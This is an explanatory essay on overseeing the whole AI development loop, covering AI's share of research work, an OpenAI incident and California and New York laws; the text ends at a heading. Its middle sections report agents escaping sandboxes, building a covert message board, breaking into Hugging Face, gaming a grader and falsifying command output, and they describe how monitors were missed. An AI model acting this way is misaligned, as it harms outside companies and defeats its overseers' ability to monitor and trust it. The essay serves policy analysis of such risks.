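# Oversight of the whole AI development loop, not only the finished model

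## The AI development loop and why oversight has centred on finished models

Oversight of the AI development loop means supervising the whole process by which one AI model helps produce the next. Most existing oversight covers only the finished model, around the time of its public release. This narrow focus mattered little when people did nearly all the work of building a model, but it matters more now that the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have models do a large and growing part of that work.

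The models in question are large language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to carry out tasks. A developer can turn such a model into an agent by placing it inside software, called a scaffold, that gives it tools, a memory and instructions to keep going until a job is done. An agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, for hours if necessary.

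### One turn of the loop

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, divides the work of building a new model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Both happen at every stage of the loop, and AI's role in each has grown at a different speed.

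Each turn of the loop begins with choosing experiments. A full training run is expensive, so researchers first try their ideas on small models, such as a different mix of data, a change to the learning procedure, or a new kind of practice task. AI agents write and run the code for these trials, and they increasingly suggest trials of their own. People still make most of the decisions about which questions are worth answering.

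Next, developers prepare the data by collecting text and code, removing duplicates and junk, and adding material written by existing models, such as worked solutions and practice problems. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Models can also do much of the filtering. This is an active research field. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and places 340 of them under methods in which a model learns from data, rewards or teaching signals that it generates itself.

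Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Long runs on large clusters of chips often break down, and someone has to find the cause. Anthropic describes one case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's own model, access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This would normally have taken a person two to three days.

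Later in training, the model attempts tasks, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be software tests, a proof checker, a person or another model acting as judge. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a mistake in the grader can become a habit in the model. Chen and colleagues regard this as the weak point of the whole process. Self-training works in areas such as code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but gets worse elsewhere. Models that reward themselves also learn to exploit their own judges.

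The developer also tests the model for ability and dangerous behaviour, and here too models write some of the tests and grade some of the answers. Anthropic, for example, uses a Claude model to judge how often Claude succeeds at coding tasks.

The last stage of the loop is internal use, which means a developer's use of its own model, including for research, whether or not the public can use that model. It can begin well before release. Anthropic's charts, for example, mark the date staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, separately from its launch date. Staff use the new model to work on code, experiments, data and graders for its successor, which starts the loop again. A generation is one pass through the loop, from the start of work on a model to its use in building the next. In practice the stages overlap, and a half-trained version of a model may already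 be doing useful work.

### Assistance, automation and recursive self-improvement

People use "AI building AI" for at least three different situations, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

When a researcher asks a model to write a function, reads the result and pastes it in, the researcher is using the model as an assistant. The researcher plans the work and does most of it, and the pace of progress depends mainly on how many hours the researcher works.

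AI research automation means handing research and engineering tasks to AI, to varying degrees. When automation is mostly complete, agents do nearly all the coding and experimenting while people choose directions and judge results. Progress then depends on how fast people can decide and review.

Recursive self-improvement means that an AI designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same, with little or no human work. Anthropic expects that the pace would then depend on the supply of computing power and on how quickly the systems found more efficient methods, and that people would mostly be limited to checking. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual activity would also outdo people at designing machines, and so could design an even better one. He called the runaway process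 that would result an "intelligence explosion".

No developer reports having reached that point. Anthropic writes that it has not, and that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable. It describes three possible futures: progress stalls, automation deepens while people continue to steer, or the loop closes entirely. It thinks the evidence points to the second. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar stage at that company. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can do work that would take an experienced researcher several days, provided the research is clearly specified and a person directs it. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy. Researchers disagree about how much human involvement a loop can contain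 and still count as recursive.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected that the report's argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. A safeguard that takes effect only at full recursive self-improvement could therefore come after much of the acceleration it was meant to govern.

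### How much of the work AI does

The Anthropic Institute's essay contains the most detailed public evidence from inside a developer. Its best-known figure is that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure is, if anything, too low, because the company's attribution method has gaps and the remainder includes code generated by ordinary software. However, the figure does not measure who decided that the code was worth writing.

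Output per engineer rose as well. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic itself calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality, and models may spend more lines than a person would on the same function. There is a further reason not to read eight times the code as eight times the research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation, states that speeding up one part of a process leaves the rest as the limit:

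overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of time that the faster part used to take, and s is how much faster it has become. Suppose, for illustration, that coding took half of an engineer's time and AI made it eight times as fast. The whole job would then go about 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast coding would only double the pace. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because human review of code has become a bottleneck. It has partly addressed this by having Claude review the code too. In a retrospective check, the company found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website.

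Staff impressions are more optimistic. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR had found that an earlier staff survey, in the February risk report, offered little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at this kind of estimate.

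Two of the institute's other results come from controlled tasks, which makes them easier to interpret but harder to generalise from. In one, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speedup in real training. Still, Claude improved rapidly on this one fixed task, from below a skilled person's level to far above it.

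The other task was closer to open research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a problem from AI safety: can a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one? The score runs from a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, to a ceiling, the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers:

share of the gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, designing every experiment themselves, over 800 cumulative hours and with about $18,000 of computing. That is perhaps ten times the hours two people work in a week, so the effort was not equal, though the agents' time cost only about $22 an hour. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, which seriously limits how far the result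 can be read as automated progress on frontier models.

Models are still weakest at choosing what to do next. Anthropic tried to measure this using 129 moments from real research sessions, picked because the researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A judge model that knew how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

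Newer figures are consistent with this. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That is well below the 80% for code, as expected if leading work is harder than writing code. International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026) cites Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August, on its most-used internal platform alone. At OpenAI, agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, though this figure doesn't measure the value of the agents' work.

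All these figures come from the developers, who choose what to count and what to publish. Outside checks are only beginning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the overall effect on progress, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Why the rules attach to release

Regulators have good reasons to act when a model goes on sale. Release has a clear date, so everyone knows when a duty falls due. It involves a fixed version of the model, which testers can examine repeatedly. It also creates identifiable users, whom the rules can protect and who can complain. Governments can do all this without looking inside research programmes, which companies guard closely.

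American practice in 2026 follows this pattern. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's main testing body for commercial AI. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards might hide. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that these continue in updated form.

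President Trump added a second channel on June 2. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release such a model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that officials cut this window from a drafted maximum of 90 days after industry representatives argued that it would slow releases. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

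This arrangement has weaknesses even as a check on finished models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways it could fail: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the engineer Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside party to catch errors. Outsiders cannot easily judge the arrangement because the government has kept the details secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised the framework in August without publishing it. By early November the administration had declined to hand over key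 documents even after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The word "voluntary" also understates the government's leverage. In June it used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models effectively off the market, then worked with the company on their security before they became available again (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). But that power, too, concerned whether outsiders could use a model.

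### What a test before release misses

A developer might finish a model in January, start using it internally at once and plan to release it in June. A 30-day pre-release government review would begin in May, after the model had spent four months writing code, producing data and building graders for its successor. If the reviewers found a serious fault, the developer could protect the public from that model by withholding it, but the code, data and graders would already have gone into the next one. If the developer had decided never to release the model, there would have been no review.

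The order lets developers ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies, and CAISI has tested unreleased models. But neither arrangement makes a developer wait for the results before using the model in its own research. The order's tests also concern cyber capability, and a model could be very good at AI research without crossing a threshold for hacking.

Internal use of a model mostly lacks the features that make release convenient for regulators. It often has no single start date. The system also keeps changing as staff modify scaffolds and swap in newer versions of the model. Thousands of agents working together with access to a training cluster may do things that one model in a test environment would not. The developer is the user, so there is no customer to complain, and a mistake may harm people with no connection to the company or users of a model two generations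 later.

Testing each successor model before release, as the present approach does, will sometimes catch faults it has inherited. This depends on the fault being visible in the finished model and on the tests being independent of the models that helped create the fault. Anthropic raises the possibility that rare misalignment in today's models (behaviour at odds with what their developers intend) could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. It presents this as a risk and gives no evidence that it has happened. Testing a successor also does nothing about harm that a model causes while it is still in internal use.

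Tests at release are still useful, since release is when a model reaches the most people. Proposals to oversee the loop would add three tasks. The first is to monitor the process while it runs, including how much of the research AI performs, what the agents have access to, and who checks them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring the share of research that AI leads, the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power. The second is to keep a record of the earlier models, data, graders and code that went into each model, so that investigators who find a fault can look for its source and for other models that share it. The third is to limit how much more capable a new model may be than the last, or how soon it may start building its successor, so that people have time to examine it first.

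## How the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident did harm before any release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. All of the harm happened during training and testing, before most oversight begins.

On August 26, OpenAI published a summary of its own investigation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a longer technical report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to produce it. OpenAI limited their investigation to the agents' behaviour, mostly between July 7 and 13, and could redact non-public information.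 OpenAI's safeguards and earlier training runs were out of scope, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the warnings it missed.

### Training in May and June

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models with reinforcement learning, the graded practice late in training. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many of the agents had no internet access and no permitted way to contact one another, but they could download software from an internal OpenAI server that was connected to the internet.

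Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. On May 12 an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the server to ask whether any other agent had it. The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. By May 26 agents were reaching the internet through the server, partly with information from the board.

Training rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and got a high score. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning its models write out as they work, and found that agents probed the surrounding systems more and more often over one of the training runs behind the research model. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also rose sharply during that run. OpenAI had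 also deliberately trained this model to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

An internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. This information did not reach the leaders who handled the security response in July.

### Testing in June and July

The next events happened during testing. ExploitGym is a cybersecurity test in which an agent must exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI runs it with reduced safeguards to measure the most a model can do. On June 26, agents taking this test gained administrator control of the software server.

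A security tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The run continued until the agents' traffic knocked the server offline on July 4. OpenAI then rebuilt the server, which incidentally wiped the board, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents had a new board running by the following day.

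METR found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in this round used the new board. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for nearly all of the activity. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, accounted for roughly 5%.

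The incident again began with impossible tasks. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they started looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Under either explanation, the agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how they had obtained the flags and would have accepted the ones they already had.

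Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company went beyond their task, and then carried on. According to Redwood Research's web edition of the investigation (2026), 533 agents were active on the board during the main attack and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. A few refused, and some objected to particular tactics. METR found that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, so testing one agent at a time would have missed what the group could do.

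### Damage and discovery

The agents got into Hugging Face by combining previously unknown flaws in the company's software with login credentials that other people had left exposed online. They ran their own code on 41 of its production dataset servers, and in under 13 hours went from controlling one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They downloaded four private code repositories, took credentials for the company's cloud accounts and messaging platform, and copied some private data into public datasets. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products.

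Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. It announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but did not know which model was behind the attack. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

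Meanwhile the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, and on July 19 they gained administrator control of a research cluster. Their activity set off an alert. While investigating it, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on July 20 the two companies realised they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, almost eight weeks after its staff first saw the message board.

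A different research model also took part on July 19. It came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release next. Its agents regained administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server. One model's agents had in effect passed their progress to another's through shared infrastructure, without any training, so nobody could have found the link by examining the second model or its training data.

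### Which checks applied

OpenAI's formal policy for severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, did not require safeguards at this stage. It requires them before deployment for a model with "High" capability, but during development only for a model that reaches "Critical". OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra was the first model it had labeled Critical, so no model met that condition in July.

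The government's voluntary tests are for models headed for release, which the research model was not. Outsiders had examined agents inside the companies once before, when METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from agents in internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment covered a single month and ended on March 16, eight weeks before the first note appeared on the server.

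The only remaining safeguards were OpenAI's own security and monitoring. OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It ran them on many of its training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors with the incident in mind. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 nobody stopped the run.

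Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified the output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only in small trials. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. Both investigations found that the agents were nearly always trying to fool the automated grader, and rarely people.

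Test results for the finished product might have looked reassuring. After the incident, OpenAI gave models the same kind of task with the instructions and scaffold that ChatGPT customers get, and found that this could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The version that researchers use can therefore be far more dangerous than the one that customers use. The attack also arose from a capability test that OpenAI runs to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Requiring more such tests would create more chances for an attack like this one, unless someone also oversees how developers run them.

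### Pauses and staged reviews

OpenAI shut down the research model and related models in late July and restricted access to their weights. It missed one version, which it found and shut down on July 29.

On August 18, OpenAI announced a pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. Eight days later, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. By then, OpenAI required reasoning monitors on all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It had also adopted a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, the June 27 run would probably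 have stopped if the alert had counted as severe.

The first round of fixes did not prevent a second escape. On September 20 another research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the network filtering, and OpenAI's kill switch failed, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The model gained only limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now.

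OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It had its strongest models attack the new training environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Finding these weaknesses in a deliberate exercise is better than finding them during training, but the results suggest that no one should treat a sandbox as secure just because it passed its last inspection.

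In November OpenAI described three stages in *Managing frontier AI risk*: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. During research, models stay in sandboxes. Internal deployment involves alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment adds protection against misuse by customers. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also halt the output of any research job within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

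The review before internal deployment matters most for the development loop because it requires someone to decide whether a model is ready before it starts helping staff build its successor. But the review would probably not have prevented the July attack, because the research model was still in testing. Only better containment and monitoring, or a decision to stop the run, could have done that. OpenAI also carries out these reviews itself and can change the rules.

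### Was it just bad computer security?

A sceptic can say that the incident had little to do with AI development. Andrew Chipman of the security firm ProCircular said in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* that OpenAI should have physically separated the test environment from the public internet. Much of the evidence supports the sceptic's view. OpenAI gave its agents a shared login, which they used to build the first message board without exploiting any flaw. It also left an internet-connected server within their reach, and its staff investigated a serious alert but let the run continue. A human intruder could have exploited all these mistakes, and security teams have known for decades how to avoid them.

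Physical separation would have protected Hugging Face but not OpenAI's own cluster, and it would not have changed how the model behaved. OpenAI's training had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. Agents with that habit become more dangerous once staff give them real access to code and computing clusters, as AI research requires.

Anthropic has reported similar incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more cases of agents clearly violating their developers' or users' intentions across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The Anthropic cases suggest that agents under pressure to score well will try to escape test environments at other companies too. If the whole industry has weak security, that is a reason for more oversight of training and testing, since a check at release comes too late to find a badly secured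 test environment.

The case is much less informative about recursive self-improvement. The agents were trying to pass a test, not design a successor, and neither investigation reports that their work made a later model more capable. The same thing could have happened at a developer whose models were improving slowly, so the incident alone is weak evidence for limiting the pace of progress.

The incident also shows that access to information is not enough. OpenAI's staff saw the message board in late May and again on June 27. An outside observer with the same information might have raised the alarm or agreed with the on-call staff that the run could continue. On both occasions, OpenAI had no rule about which signs require a halt, and no one had the duty to order one.

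## American rules on the internal use of AI models

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was already subject to a law on the internal use of its models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest developers to explain how they manage severe risks from models they use in-house, and to send summaries of their risk assessments to the state. But it lets developers choose their safeguards, and it doesn't assign anyone outside the company to check that they follow their plans.

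### How SB 53 reaches inside a developer

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Because starting a training run is enough, the law can cover a company before it has a finished model.

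SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new model. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the requirement doesn't cover a model that a developer only uses internally.

The law does require every large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The law sets no minimum standard for any of this, so a developer that described a weak process and followed it would comply.

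The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow, covering only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that introduced faults into its successor's training data would meet the definition only if such an incident were a foreseeable result.

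Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the information the state receives depends on what each developer decided to assess. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use, so unreleased models are clearly within scope. But the attack on Hugging Face probably wouldn't have qualified. Most of the categories require death, bodily injury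 or harm on the catastrophic scale, and neither investigation reported any of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did try to fool a grader, but a lawyer could argue either way about whether that met the definition.

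SB 53 also protects employees who raise concerns, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. This leaves out most researchers and engineers, although California's general whistleblower law still applies to them. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and share those reports with their officers and directors every quarter. The staff who saw the message board in May could have used these provisions only if they already believed that it pointed to a catastrophe or a breach of the law.

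A large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The publicity and the legal record matter more than the sum to a company with revenue in the billions.

Legislators weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower protections and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also made the assessments of internal use confidential, where an earlier version would have made them public, and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

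### New York's version

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) will add a second set of duties when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators passed a different version in 2025 and replaced it the following spring. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the new version defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power, which narrows the group with the heaviest duties. The thresholds now match California's. The law applies to developers that make their models available in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). All the leading developers sell their models there, but a company that never released anything might escape the law.

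New York's RAISE Act differs from California's law mainly in who receives the information. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a new rulemaking office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers will send it summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, much as they do in California. The office could in principle use its powers to demand fuller information as methods improve. California's legislators considered giving their Attorney General a related power, to adjust which developers the law covers, but dropped the idea.

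New York also has something close to a registration system. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information in it changes materially. Because the provision covers development, it applies before release, but it requires only a filing and does not make the model subject to approval. New York will also require incident reports sooner, within 72 hours, and will allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

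### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI said had helped to create itself. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay by the AI policy analyst Dean Ball, quotes the announcement. OpenAI's researchers had used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for the release, and early versions of the model had helped to improve the training of later ones. The model thus contributed to the development loop before it was finished, but people were still in charge of the work, so this was partial automation of AI research and not recursive self-improvement.

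SB 53 imposed no special duty on OpenAI because of this. The company had to follow its own framework and, by the time of release, publish a report that included summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. OpenAI had been publishing its *Preparedness Framework* voluntarily for more than two years, but this was its first model release since the law's transparency provisions took effect, and breaking the framework could now lead to a penalty.

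Within 24 hours the Midas Project, an AI safety watchdog group, alleged on X that OpenAI had broken SB 53 and could owe millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for models with this rating, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

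The dispute was over what OpenAI had meant by a passage in its own document and whether its judgement of the model's autonomy was sound. Outsiders could read the passage but could not check the judgement. The Office of Emergency Services collects reports but cannot rule on whether a developer has followed its framework. The Attorney General can sue, but a court would take months or years to decide, and by then OpenAI would have moved on to other models. The Midas Project could not itself sue for the penalty. No independent auditor had looked at the question beforehand, because the legislature had removed the audit requirement.

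OpenAI could also change the passage. SB 53 lets a developer modify its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is sensible when methods are changing quickly, but it lets a company settle an ambiguity in its own favour for every later model.

Ball took no side on the allegation because he was advising an organisation writing a report on how SB 53 was working. He was more interested in the fact that people had to argue about it on the internet at all.

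### Ball's case for private auditors

Ball thinks that automating AI research could lead to anything from a sharp acceleration, with noticeably better models every month or two, to an intelligence explosion. He considers this uncertainty the most important fact for policymakers. By his account, the public in early 2026 relied mostly on faith in the developers, and no law set safety standards for frontier models or required any particular testing for AI systems that other AI systems had engineered.

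Ball nevertheless opposes writing such standards now. He doubts that officials could design good ones, and thinks the attempt would probably make safety practices worse. He also expects advanced AI to change which standards are technically possible, and people to understand better what they want from standards. He therefore considers it "only arguably a weakness" that SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers choose their own safeguards. He is much more troubled that neither law includes a way to check, before something goes wrong, whether developers do what they say.

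Ball models his proposal on financial auditing. Walmart must publish its accounts, but investors trust the numbers because a private firm has audited them. The auditors apply accounting principles that a private nonprofit writes under a federal regulator's oversight. Ball estimates that audit fees average less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue. He wants private organisations, also under federal oversight, to verify AI developers' claims about safety and security and report their findings, partly in public. These organisations could also help to turn good practice into technical standards, and brief the government on how automated research affects jobs, competition and national security.

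Ball prefers private bodies because governments struggle to recruit experts and to buy and use technology. He expects the auditors to rely heavily on AI. The system wouldn't necessarily need a new law, because an insurer could agree to cover some of a developer's legal liability only if the developer passed an audit.

Ball concedes that this could fail in several ways. Audits might require so much money and organisational effort that new companies could not enter the field. The industry might capture the auditors, who could then become less rigorous or join established companies in lobbying for rules that keep out competitors. Audits might also become a box-ticking exercise. He says that any proposal has to deal with these problems directly, but he leaves the design for later. He also discloses roles at organisations that work on verification and a small equity stake in an AI insurance startup.

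He thinks legislators were probably right to strike the audit duties from SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The drafts did not settle who would do the audits, what qualifications they would need, who would assess the auditors or how they would stay financially independent. The California committee gives a more political explanation, listing the deletion among the concessions to opponents, but both explanations can be true. Legislators had also seen part of the practical problem. The same committee explained in an earlier analysis of *SB 53* that they had delayed the audits until 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. Deleting the requirement removed guaranteed demand that might have helped the industry grow.

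The analogy with accounting is imperfect because a financial auditor compares the books with detailed principles that apply to every company, while an AI auditor under Ball's plan would begin by comparing a developer's conduct with promises the developer wrote. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, an auditor with access to OpenAI's tests could have judged within weeks whether the evidence on autonomy was sound. It could also have decided how to read the disputed passage, provided both sides accepted its authority. But it could not have judged whether OpenAI had promised enough, because that would require common standards, which Ball thinks nobody can write yet.

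Some of this checking has since begun by private agreement, with METR staff embedded at Anthropic, but no American law requires it.

### The White House Accord

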